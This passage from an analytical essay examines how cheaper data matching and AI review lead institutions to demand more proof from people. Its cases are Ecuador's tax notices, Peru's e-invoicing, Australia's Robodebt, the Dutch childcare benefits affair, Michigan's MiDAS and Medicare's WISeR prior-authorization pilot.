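Some of those costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues argue that a firm might leave out genuine costs as well as revenue to look small, since officials consider whether reported profit is plausible for a firm's size. But they doubt that honest mistakes explain most of the pattern. Of the firms notified, 28% had originally reported no revenue, and firms most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check.

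The study compares each firm's returns before and after the notice, without a randomised control group. This is reasonable because firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns. The comparison is better evidence of what the notices did than of why the authority sent them. But the returns were already on file and the tax rate hadn't changed for over 20 years, so a new tax rule is unlikely to explain the notices. The newly usable data almost certainly made them possible.

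In Ecuador, then, new data led the tax authority to send firms more letters questioning their returns. Responding took little work, since firms could amend their returns online without sending any documents, and only 1,265 amended returns came in. Filing monthly lists of purchases was a much larger task. About 66,000 firms were active in an average year, so they could file close to 800,000 lists annually. Firms supply the lists partly to claim deductions on their own tax, but the authority also uses them to question other firms, so counting only the letters would miss most of the work that goes into producing them.

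The notices raised about $2 million in tax. If every firm in the last two rounds had accepted the authority's revenue figure and not changed its reported costs, those rounds would have raised $193 million. The authority had to send auditors in person to find out which of the newly reported costs were genuine, and it told the researchers that it was starting to follow up.

### Invoices in Peru and card payments in the United States

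Peru's data covered more of each firm's accounts. Its tax authority moved firms from paper to electronic invoices in stages, which created another natural experiment. *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) found that reported sales, purchases and VAT liabilities all rose by more than 5% in the first year after a firm switched. The effect was concentrated among small firms and in industries where evasion had been more common.

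Purchases rose here too, but they didn't offset the increase in sales. If a firm's sales go from 100 to 105 and its purchases from 70 to 73.5, the difference, on which VAT is due, still grows by 5%. One likely reason is that an electronic invoice documents both sides of a sale, so a firm that invents a purchase needs a matching invoice from a supplier. In Ecuador, by contrast, a firm could put the extra cost under a heading that no supplier had reported.

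An earlier version of the research, *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance*, interprets the results as a mixture of lower compliance costs and stronger deterrence. The 5% figure alone can't separate these effects. Paperwork became lighter if firms reported more because invoicing software made it easier, but it may have stayed the same or grown if they reported more because they feared detection, and small firms still had to pay for the switch.

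It also cannot show whether the tax authority asked firms fewer questions, because reported sales would rise whether the authority used the invoices to fill in returns automatically or to send out more queries. The effect on revenue depended partly on Peru's VAT refund system, which had its own problems. A firm waiting for a refund bears a cost that doesn't appear in its sales or purchases.

Evidence from Rwanda also leaves it unclear whether electronic invoicing reduces firms' administrative burden overall. Murasi, Karangwa and Kotsogiannis, in *E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance*, used all tax filings from 2012 to 2019 and found that electronic invoicing raised firms' net VAT payments and made VAT audits more efficient. A firm under audit could face fewer questions because the auditor already has the invoices. But if each audit takes less staff time, the authority can also carry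 out more of them.

US card companies have reported businesses' card sales to the IRS since 2011. *Does Credit Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod et al., 2015) examines how small businesses responded. Carrillo and colleagues cite its results as consistent with their own finding that closer monitoring of one part of a tax return can increase misreporting in another.

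The card data replaces few of the questions on a small business's return. A café owner still has to report her cash sales and her expenses, which the card company doesn't know about. She also has to reconcile a new figure with her own books, and the two may differ for innocent reasons, such as tips or refunds. The data would save her work only if it covered enough of her business for the IRS to calculate part of the return itself.

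### Who pays for an unanswered letter

When an Ecuadorian firm ignored its notice, the return it had already filed usually stood, whereas Indiana ended a person's benefits if they did not reply. Both institutions could send letters cheaply, but only Indiana could act on a missing reply without spending more. That difference probably mattered more to the people and firms receiving the letters than the quality of the software.

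The IRS's correspondence audits are closer to Indiana's system. The IRS writes to a taxpayer and asks for documents to support an item on the return. If the item is the Earned Income Tax Credit, for low-paid workers, a parent may have to send school or medical records with addresses and dates showing that her child lived with her for more than half the year. If she doesn't reply, the IRS can disallow the credit.

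A parent who doesn't reply to the audit letter loses the credit whether she was ineligible, had moved before the letter came or couldn't get a note from the school. Like a procedural denial, a disallowance for lack of reply is therefore poor evidence that the claim was wrong. Counting it as an error caught makes the audit look more accurate than it is. If the experience discourages an eligible parent from claiming in later years, she loses the credit in those years too.

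The difference also affects which cases seem worth pursuing. A tax office has much less reason to pass over small disputed amounts if it can withhold a credit until documents arrive than if it has to visit the firm to collect. AI that picks out returns to question would lower the office's costs further.

### Applying the four tests

Indiana, Ecuador and Peru are the three cases with enough evidence to set against the four things a study has to establish.

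| Test | Indiana | Ecuador | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing capacity rose | Apparently not, since the backlog grew | Yes, for comparing revenue figures | Probably |
| Information requests rose | Yes, at least for documents resubmitted for scanning | Yes, almost 8,000 notices | Unknown |
| Capacity caused the rise | No; the move to paperless files did, as part of a wider reform | Very likely | Unknown |
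| Total respondent cost rose | Very probably, though nobody counted the hours | Probably, but not by much | Unclear |

Ecuador is the best example of cheaper processing leading to more requests, and the extra burden on those who answered seems to have been small. The harm is clearest in Indiana, but its main cause was too little processing capacity. Service centres received documents faster than they could read them, and people lost benefits as a result. In terms of the small model, the processing cost, c, had hardly fallen once lost files and unanswered calls are counted.

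Current AI could prevent much of that failure. It can recognise a payslip in a phone photo and file it under the right case within seconds, so it is well suited to a backlog of 283,000 documents. It could also tell an applicant exactly which page is missing, as the Indiana court wanted, at almost no cost to the office. If Indiana had used such a system and kept its caseworkers, the effect on enrolment might have been small or even positive.

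The rules on missing documents would still matter, because where one missing page means a refusal, faster software would mean an earlier refusal, possibly before a relative can help. The difference between Indiana's three programmes would probably carry over too, since it seems to have come largely from how often people had to prove their eligibility. An office that used AI to check eligibility for cash aid every month could lose more eligible people than Indiana did, even if it never misplaced a document.

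AI would change the Ecuadorian case in a less welcome way for respondents. The tax authority couldn't afford to check "Other Administrative Costs" because that meant visiting firms and going through their records. If AI let it read receipts cheaply, it could ask every firm with a suspicious increase in these costs to upload them. The evidence from Ecuador suggests that a rebound should appear first in the parts of a return that only the firm itself reports. Honest firms with untidy records would then have to find receipts to meet the same demand as firms that invented their costs.

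## Public inquiries into automated benefit checks

Enrolment records from Indiana show roughly how many people lost benefits, but not what officials knew when they designed the system. A public inquiry can find that out because it can make an agency hand over e-mails, drafts and legal advice, and can question the people who wrote them. Official investigators have examined automated benefit checks in Australia and the Netherlands in this way, and auditors and the state itself have reviewed a similar system in Michigan.

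### What an inquiry can establish

The most detailed evidence comes from Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that demanded repayment of benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. A summary of its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, explains that it quotes e-mails and briefs at length because there was so little direct evidence of what happened.

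Documents are especially useful for establishing the order of events. The commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), starts in late 2014, when government lawyers warned that the scheme's method might not be consistent with benefit law. In February 2015 a minister approved further work on the plan, based on a paper stating that the law would have to change. By early March the draft Cabinet proposal stated that no new law was needed and didn't mention the method. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought the plan had fundamentally changed in between.

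An individual's intent is harder to prove. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which questioned more than 40 witnesses. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The report cleared the other four of corruption.

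An investigation can also reach the wrong conclusion if officials mislead the investigators. As acting Ombudsman, Glenn (2017) reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that Robodebt's debts were accurate, given the information the government had. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years. His report is still the best source on how the scheme worked day to day.

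Governments set up public inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, not to study offices that matched their records carefully and bothered few people. The three cases therefore show that cheap matching can lead to mass demands for proof, but they cannot show how often it does.

### How Robodebt turned a discrepancy into a debt

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, so someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help for those two weeks. But employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office as a total for the year, or for the part of it they said the person had worked. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared these totals with the earnings recipients reported. When the two differed, an official checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, the official required the employer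 to supply payroll records.

Robodebt began in 2015 and moved online in 2016. In the online version, the process had four steps:

1. Software compared the tax office's figure with the earnings the person had declared.
2. If they differed, it sent a letter asking the person to go online and confirm or update the figure.
3. If the person didn't answer, confirmed the total or left some fortnights blank, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year.
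4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in any fortnight, the software raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits from July to December, then starts a job in January that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of the Australian tax year in June, she has worked 13 fortnights and earned A$26,000. She correctly declared no earnings while on benefits. If her employer reported that she worked the whole tax year, averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and assigns her A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

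Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850, and the penalty raises this to A$6,435, almost everything she received. The averaging also understates her income from January to June, but this doesn't help her because she claimed nothing in those months.

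Students were especially exposed to harm from averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert witness to the royal commission points out in Austaxpolicy. Averaging doesn't harm people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and it gave some people with uneven earnings a more favourable result than their actual earnings would have.

One of Glenn's cases closely matches the example. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved, and then claimed unemployment benefit. The software spread her pay from that job across the whole tax year and raised a debt of A$5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and her employment contract, but the department also wanted payslips and a certificate from the employer, which had since changed hands several times. When she asked whether officials could contact the employer, they told her it was her responsibility. Her debt eventually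 fell to zero.

The reviews went back about five years, but the department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. The letters also left out the compliance team's phone number. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, officials did this deliberately to force people to reply online.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Before 2015, data matching produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious and left the rest because of the cost of reviewing them by hand. Glenn reports that the department then planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, some 39 times as many. At full speed, the online system sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of discrepancies staff had previously investigated in a year.

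The online system saved staff time by dropping most of the steps in a manual review, so that in most cases officials would do nothing. If each manual review had taken an official three hours, for example, the old caseload would have needed about 35 full-time staff, and 783,000 reviews would have needed nearly 1,400.

But someone still had to do much of that work. Glenn lists four main sources of efficiency. Two were automatic letters and online debt calculation. The other two came from giving tasks to the recipient. He writes that the project "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual, who had to find the evidence that the department used to request from employers and type it in.

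Nobody added up the hours recipients spent on this, but individual cases give some idea. Mr J received a demand for A$92.28. He spent more than an hour and a half on three phone calls, visited an office and repeatedly tried to use a website that kept crashing. The department dropped the debt once he told it his earnings. Ms C, whose debt fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55, said she had missed shifts while on the phone to the department and later lost her job because of the stress. Both cases come from people who complained, so they are probably worse than average, although complaints may also miss people who paid a false debt without disputing it.

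Many people didn't respond. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% contacted the department after the first letter. Some letters went to old addresses, and some recipients had left the benefit system years earlier. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The department saved less than it expected. So many people needed help with the online system that it had to bring in many temporary staff. The government had forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. After the courts and its own lawyers rejected averaging, it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

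Former benefit recipients received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022 under the first robodebt class action settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, to be shared by about 125,000 registered claimants. That is an average of A$3,800 each. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that some of those affected went without food or died by suicide.

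### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For several years it used a risk-detection algorithm to help decide whom to suspect of fraud. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the policy wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

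Parents under suspicion had to produce complete records of their childcare and what they had paid for it. If the records had even a small gap, the authority could reclaim the entire allowance. Suppose a parent received €8,000 for a year's care and could account for everything except €100 of her own contribution. She owed the full €8,000 under this all-or-nothing rule, whereas a proportionate rule might have required her to repay a few hundred euros at most.

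Errors in official records made it harder for parents to clear themselves. Peeters and Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, trace the parents' exclusion partly to how Dutch agencies' databases are linked. An office that relies on another's record inherits any mistake in it, and the citizen has to get it corrected. She may first have to find out which office made the mistake, and the official she is talking to may have no power to change it. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, call systems that shut people out in this way "digital cages".

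Linked databases can spare people paperwork when the records are accurate. But a person with an incorrect record may need to provide more proof than if the office had asked her for the information, because she has to disprove a record that several agencies already accept.

The Dutch affair is weaker evidence of a rebound than Robodebt is, because a risk model can change who gets checked without increasing the number of checks, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the estimate of 26,000 people. It is better evidence of how a very strict standard of proof can affect people once software has flagged them as suspect.

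### Michigan's findings of fraud

Michigan introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS for unemployment claims in late 2013. The state designed it to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). When the records on a claim didn't agree, the system sent the claimant an automated questionnaire. If she didn't answer, it could find by default that she had committed fraud. Fraud is a much more serious finding than overpayment, which can result from an honest mistake by the worker, the employer or the agency.

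Government Technology reports that the system also reopened old claims, some dating back to 2007. A worker could therefore lose a case over a job she had left six years earlier because she missed a message from an agency she no longer dealt with.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% were wrongly flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people while operating without human backup. It then reviewed about 28,000 more findings in which staff had played some part and found a lower but still significant error rate.

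That difference suggests human review helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Bridge Michigan gives a later total of 40,000 people with valid claims whom the system had flagged for improper payments. The state agreed to reforms in 2017, and the agency has since chosen a contractor to replace MiDAS.

### The duty to prove

In all three places, people had to disprove a suspicion that an office had based on records it already held. Comparing those records by computer cost very little per case, but finding out which record was right was expensive, and the office left most of that work to the person it suspected.

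Robodebt shows this shift most clearly because the department had the legal power to demand payroll records but stopped using it. A former employee without that power has to ask for them as a favour, perhaps from a manager she fell out with, and may have to reveal that she was on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes the change as reversing the onus of proof.

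The department told Glenn that it had substantially reduced the requirement for documentary evidence, since many people could type in their earnings without uploading anything. But they still had to find their payslips to enter the right figures for each fortnight of 2011, and a count of the documents they submitted could leave out that work entirely.

As in Indiana, the office could act when someone did not reply, without spending more. In Australia, the person who did not reply was also given a debt, so a letter that never arrived could look like a success in the department's accounts.

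Tax office letters to employers have now also drawn comparisons with Robodebt. In November 2026, Australia's treasurer confirmed a pause in the office's "nudge" letters about compulsory pension contributions, according to *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026). The tax office responded to the criticism by citing the A$2.2 billion it had collected in such liabilities. That total doesn't show whether the letters were accurate or how much work they created for employers who owed nothing.

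### Whether law and savings targets did the harm

One could reasonably blame Robodebt's problems on the law and the budget, and treat the software as incidental. Averaging incomes was unlawful whether staff or software did it. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, already five times the old yearly caseload. The government also wanted to recover debts and had promised savings.

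A Dutch fraud law imposed heavy penalties even for administrative errors, according to Fenger and Simonse (2024) in *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state*. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024) says that the country's highest administrative court approved the all-or-nothing approach for years, and that a parliamentary inquiry held parliament itself partly responsible. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024), so it had a strong reason to look for money.

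This argument correctly explains why the demands were so harmful, but not why there were so many. Before 2015, the Australian department already wanted to recover overpayments and knew about hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, but it left most of them alone because reviewing them cost too much. The savings target also depended on the technology, because it was based on 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The department could review tax years that far back partly because it had been able to store its matched data since 2010–11.

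The first fivefold increase, to 100,000 manual cases, came without the online system, mainly because officials no longer had to contact employers. The planned increase from 100,000 to 783,000, nearly eightfold, relied on automation. These figures only roughly separate the effects of the legal shortcut and the software, because the second figure is a plan and the department might have hired more staff. They suggest that the two multiplied each other's effects.

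A lawful version would have done far less damage, since most of the money the government later repaid or wrote off came from averaging, but it would still have made a lot of work. Glenn thought it "entirely reasonable" to ask people to explain a discrepancy, and noted that about 20% of those who received letters turned out to have no debt, about the same share as under the old process. At that rate, 4,000 people would answer questions about money they didn't owe if there were 20,000 reviews a year, and about 157,000 would if there were 783,000. The true number might well have been higher, because the old process had picked the most suspicious cases and the new one was meant to include everybody else.

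## AI review of medical records in Medicare

Robodebt compared figures that the government already held. Doctors' notes are harder for software to read, and until recently insurers could check them only by paying people to do it. Since January 2026, the US government has had private companies use AI to help review such notes in six states. Researchers can compare these states with the rest of the country. The program is the most direct test so far of whether an institution asks for more documents when processing them becomes cheaper.

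### Why traditional Medicare rarely required approval

Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. People can instead join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays these plans an amount for each member, and more for sicker members. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites an estimate that these plans had 31.6 million members in 2023 and cost $455 billion, not counting drug plans.

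Doctors who are paid for each service have a reason to provide more, and private plans keep the money they don't spend. These plans therefore make wide use of prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. Traditional Medicare has long checked some claims before or after paying them, but it required advance approval only for a short list of services, such as certain outpatient procedures and repeated non-emergency ambulance rides.

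The list stayed short partly because the law limited how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, could use prior authorization. CMS had to waive those provisions to start the new pilot, as it announced in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, 69% of insured US adults call prior authorization a burden, and 34% call it their biggest burden in getting care apart from cost. These figures don't measure how much time it takes, and clinics do much of the work.

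### The WISeR pilot

The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. It targets 41 types of service, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). These include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that already had published coverage rules and that it considered prone to fraud or overuse, and excluded emergency care.

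One technology company reviews the requests in each state. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) offered these companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews. If a company turns down a $1,000 injection and Medicare never pays for it, the company can earn a share of the $1,000. If it approves the injection, it earns nothing and still has to cover the cost of the review. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims don't have this incentive, because Medicare pays them for the cost of reviewing.

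### One request, from clinic to decision

Suppose a clinic in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection in the lower back. Its staff fill in a form with details of the patient, the doctor and the facility, plus codes for the diagnosis and the procedure. They then attach medical records. Under the March 2026 version of CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025), the records had to document:

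- a history, an examination and scans that point to a condition Medicare covers, such as nerve pain from a slipped disc
- a pain or function score from before treatment, and another on the same scale at each follow-up
- in most cases, at least four weeks of pain that gentler treatment didn't relieve or that the patient couldn't treat that way
- the number of injections planned, up to four a year for each region of the spine
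- for a repeat injection, an improvement of at least 50% that lasted three months
- the exact site, the technique and the type of imaging
- other treatment alongside the injection, and an active exercise or rehabilitation programme
- the absence of infections and other conditions that would rule out an injection

CMS has since changed the list for these injections, according to the radiologists' professional body, ACR.

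The clinic can send all this through a website, by fax or by post, and the company is supposed to answer within three days. A human clinician must review every refusal, but not approvals. After an approval, the clinic gets a tracking number to put on its claim. Medicare's computers generate these numbers in batches, which can take 24 to 36 hours, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025). The approval lasts 120 days, so a patient who has an injection every quarter may need as many as four approvals a year.

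If the company refuses, it must explain what was missing. CMS's official reasons include "insufficient documentation" that earlier treatments failed. That is more helpful than Indiana's "failure to cooperate", but it partly resembles a procedural denial, since the patient may have tried those treatments and lack only the proof. The clinic can resubmit any number of times but must send a complete request each time.

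A clinic can also treat the patient first, without requesting prior authorization. Medicare then holds the claim while the company asks for the records, which the clinic has 45 days to send. If the company decides against the claim, the clinic isn't paid for the treatment unless it wins an appeal. CMS describes prior authorization under WISeR as voluntary because clinics have this second option, but they have to send records either way.

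### How much of the paperwork is new

Before the pilot, a clinic had to send records for most of these services only if Medicare picked the claim for review. Now it has to send them every time, unless it has earned an exemption, so far more cases require records, though the number of documents per case may hardly have changed. CMS says the pilot creates no new documentation requirements, because clinics already had to keep this information to justify payment. But finding, copying and sending a note takes more work than keeping it on file.

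Having to send the file may also change what goes into it. A doctor who used to ask about a patient's exercises without writing down the answer now has a reason to record it, perhaps with AI note-taking software.

Some of the administrative work falls on patients. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an injection. On a trip in February he learned that he needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill in a form about how he felt, which it had never done before. He hasn't gone. The clinic may have wanted the follow-up pain score that CMS's guide requires. If so, meeting that one requirement would take him another five hours of driving.

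There is no official estimate of how many hours this work takes. The law that lets CMS test new ways of paying for care exempts those tests from the Paperwork Reduction Act. CMS therefore did not estimate the paperwork hours for WISeR, and the federal total excludes them. If each request took half an hour, which is only a guess, clinics would spend 50,000 hours on every 100,000 requests.

### Fewer injections, with a fading effect

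Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records. They compared traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with those in all other states and Washington, D.C., over the two years before the launch and the six months after it.

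The raw changes below come from *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). The last column gives the researchers' own estimates.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect of WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | about −20% |
| Services CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% | not statistically significant |

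More of the gap for the injections comes from growth in other states than from a decline in the pilot states, so WISeR seems to have prevented an increase as well as caused a modest fall.

The services in the last row are a check on the method. If something other than WISeR, such as a shortage of specialists, had reduced treatment in the six states, it would probably have affected these services too. They showed no significant change, which makes the other two results more credible. But the raw figures differ by about 7% in the same direction, so a small part of the apparent effect could have another cause.

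The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that clinics were learning what the companies wanted, that early problems with the process were easing, or both. Some patients may also have had their injections a few months late.

Clinics don't necessarily do less paperwork when the effect on treatment is smaller. If they send one request for every injection they still give, a 21% fall in injections means 79 requests for every 21 injections avoided, or almost four for each. A 9% fall means 91 requests for every nine avoided, or about ten for each. This estimate leaves out refused requests, resubmissions and exempt clinics, but if the effect keeps fading, the paperwork for each injection avoided will keep growing. Barnett, a physician, similarly warns that the extra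 work may bring "relatively little change in who gets care".

The study didn't measure paperwork, and it couldn't show whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. The requirement worked as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory of ordeals predicts if doctors stopped ordering injections they knew were doubtful, but it did harm if people in pain gave up after a second long drive. Both could have contributed to the 15%.

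The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization. Clinics in the pilot states had to start asking for approval when the companies began reviewing requests, and no group of states had the same rule with only human reviewers.

### Backlogs in the first months

CMS warned four of the six companies about their performance between January and March. The letters became public in October through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, summarises them:

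- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for as long as 23 days.
- In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters at all to clinics or patients, as far as CMS could tell in late February.
- In Washington, clinics complained that letters from Virtix Health were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned the company's pattern of denials.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer's website for requests still wasn't working by 5 February, a month after it should have opened.

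Genzeon accepted full responsibility and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". If so, the problems were mostly in tasks surrounding the record review, such as sending letters. The burden on clinics is much the same, because staff still have to phone when they get no answer and guess what to send next when they get a blank letter.

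The letters don't show whether anyone lost care they needed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation draws a harsher conclusion from about 1,000 pages of other records from the same lawsuit, which it released in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them as showing widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients.

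The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. According to Hanson, the hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. They had also hired staff to handle the paperwork, which is the closest any evidence so far comes to measuring respondent cost. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) cites shorter waits of 15 to 20 days, taken from the same report that carried the survey. The longer figure may include resubmissions. The survey results may not apply to the pilot as a whole, because the sample is small, the survey covers one company's worst months, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses treatments.

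GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS was legally required to submit it to Congress first. GAO also found that CMS calculates the companies' pay from requests that didn't end in a paid claim. A request that a clinic abandons could therefore count the same as one that should never have gone ahead.

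### CMS's case for the pilot

In its request for applications, CMS starts from the problem of unnecessary care, citing estimates that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unneeded procedures can also injure people. CMS notes that Medicare Advantage members receive 9.2% fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare, and it thinks prior authorization is probably a key reason.

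CMS also has some encouraging evidence from its earlier programmes. After it began requiring approval for five kinds of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, spending on them fell by about a third, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of the rule on ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Neither result shows how much time the approval requests took.

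In return for the extra work, clinics whose requests are approved can be much more certain of payment. Previously, Medicare could refuse a claim after the clinic had treated the patient. CMS also wants software to approve clear cases automatically, which would shorten the wait but not the time clinics spend preparing the request.

Several rules are meant to keep the companies from refusing too often. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency audits their decisions and cuts their pay for inaccurate ones. A company also loses its payment for a case if an appeal succeeds, and it has to review resubmissions at its own expense. The resubmission rule gives it a reason to get the first decision right, but also to prefer that clinics don't resubmit. The appeals rule helps only if someone appeals, which takes more paperwork, though AI can now help write it.

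In the small model, a company that profits when clinics give up has a negative λ because it gains from the respondent's trouble. CMS's rules raise λ towards zero or above. It is unclear whether they raise it enough, because that depends on how often CMS catches a wrong refusal and how much it then deducts.

Clinics can earn an exemption by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and getting a high enough share of them approved. CMS suggested 90% in its original notice. A clinic faces no more than ten record requests a year while exempt.

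The exemption should cut a lot of paperwork for large clinics, but a rural practice that gives eight of these injections in a period can't qualify, however good its records are. It must also learn the rules for just eight patients, and Yaver notes that rural practices often can't afford the administrative staff that large medical centres have. As with tax compliance, the paperwork therefore has a fixed cost that is proportionally larger for small practices, and the exemption widens the gap between them and large clinics.

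WISeR's future is uncertain. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines. But in June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, as it had in 2025. Neither ban became law. According to Hanson, the stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try again in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

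### Audits of Medicare Advantage plans

CMS is also asking for more medical records from private plans. It pays plans more for sicker members, so a plan can gain by reporting diagnoses that its members don't have. CMS estimates that plans overbill by about $17 billion a year. To check a plan's reported diagnoses, CMS asks for supporting medical records for a sample of the plan's members.

In May 2025, CMS (2025) announced that "by leveraging technology" it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plans each year, up from about 60. It would also check 35 to 200 members per plan, depending on the plan's size, instead of 35. The number of people covered each year would rise from about 2,100 (60 × 35) to between 19,250 (550 × 35) and 110,000 (550 × 200), which is 9 to 52 times as many.

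According to Ropes & Gray, CMS previously selected plans for review because their figures looked unusual. Now plans with nothing suspicious in their data have to respond to reviews too, much as Robodebt expanded from checking the most suspicious discrepancies to checking all of them.

CMS credits technology for the expansion, which makes it look like a clear case of rebound, but the agency also planned to increase its medical coders, the staff who check diagnoses against records, from 40 to about 2,000. That fifty-fold rise is enough to handle nearly the whole increase in members without any new software. However, CMS also needed extra capacity to clear seven years of overdue audits, so the software may still matter.

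A 2023 rule also made bigger samples more valuable by letting CMS apply the error rate in a sample to the whole plan. If CMS had paid a plan $1 billion and the sample showed a 5% overpayment, it could reclaim $50 million. Before the rule, it could reclaim only the overpayments for the members it had checked. In the small model, this change raises b, the value of information, which increases requests even if processing costs stay the same. A federal court struck down the rule in September 2025, and the government has appealed.

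CMS also reduced its demands. RISE Health's *CMS update* describes a later memo that limits plans to two records for each diagnosis category CMS audits, down from five. If members have as many diagnoses as before and plans always send the maximum, the total number of records would rise by a factor of about 4 to 21, instead of 9 to 52. The limit may save less work than that suggests, because a plan might still search all of a patient's records to find the best two.

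CMS had also planned to give insurers three months to find the records, but after they complained, it restored the old five-month deadline. It spread new audits across the year and left all decisions about overpayments to human coders. These concessions fit the prediction that requests grow less where respondents have influence. Unlike people who received Robodebt letters, insurers could meet with the agency and explain what the audits would cost them.

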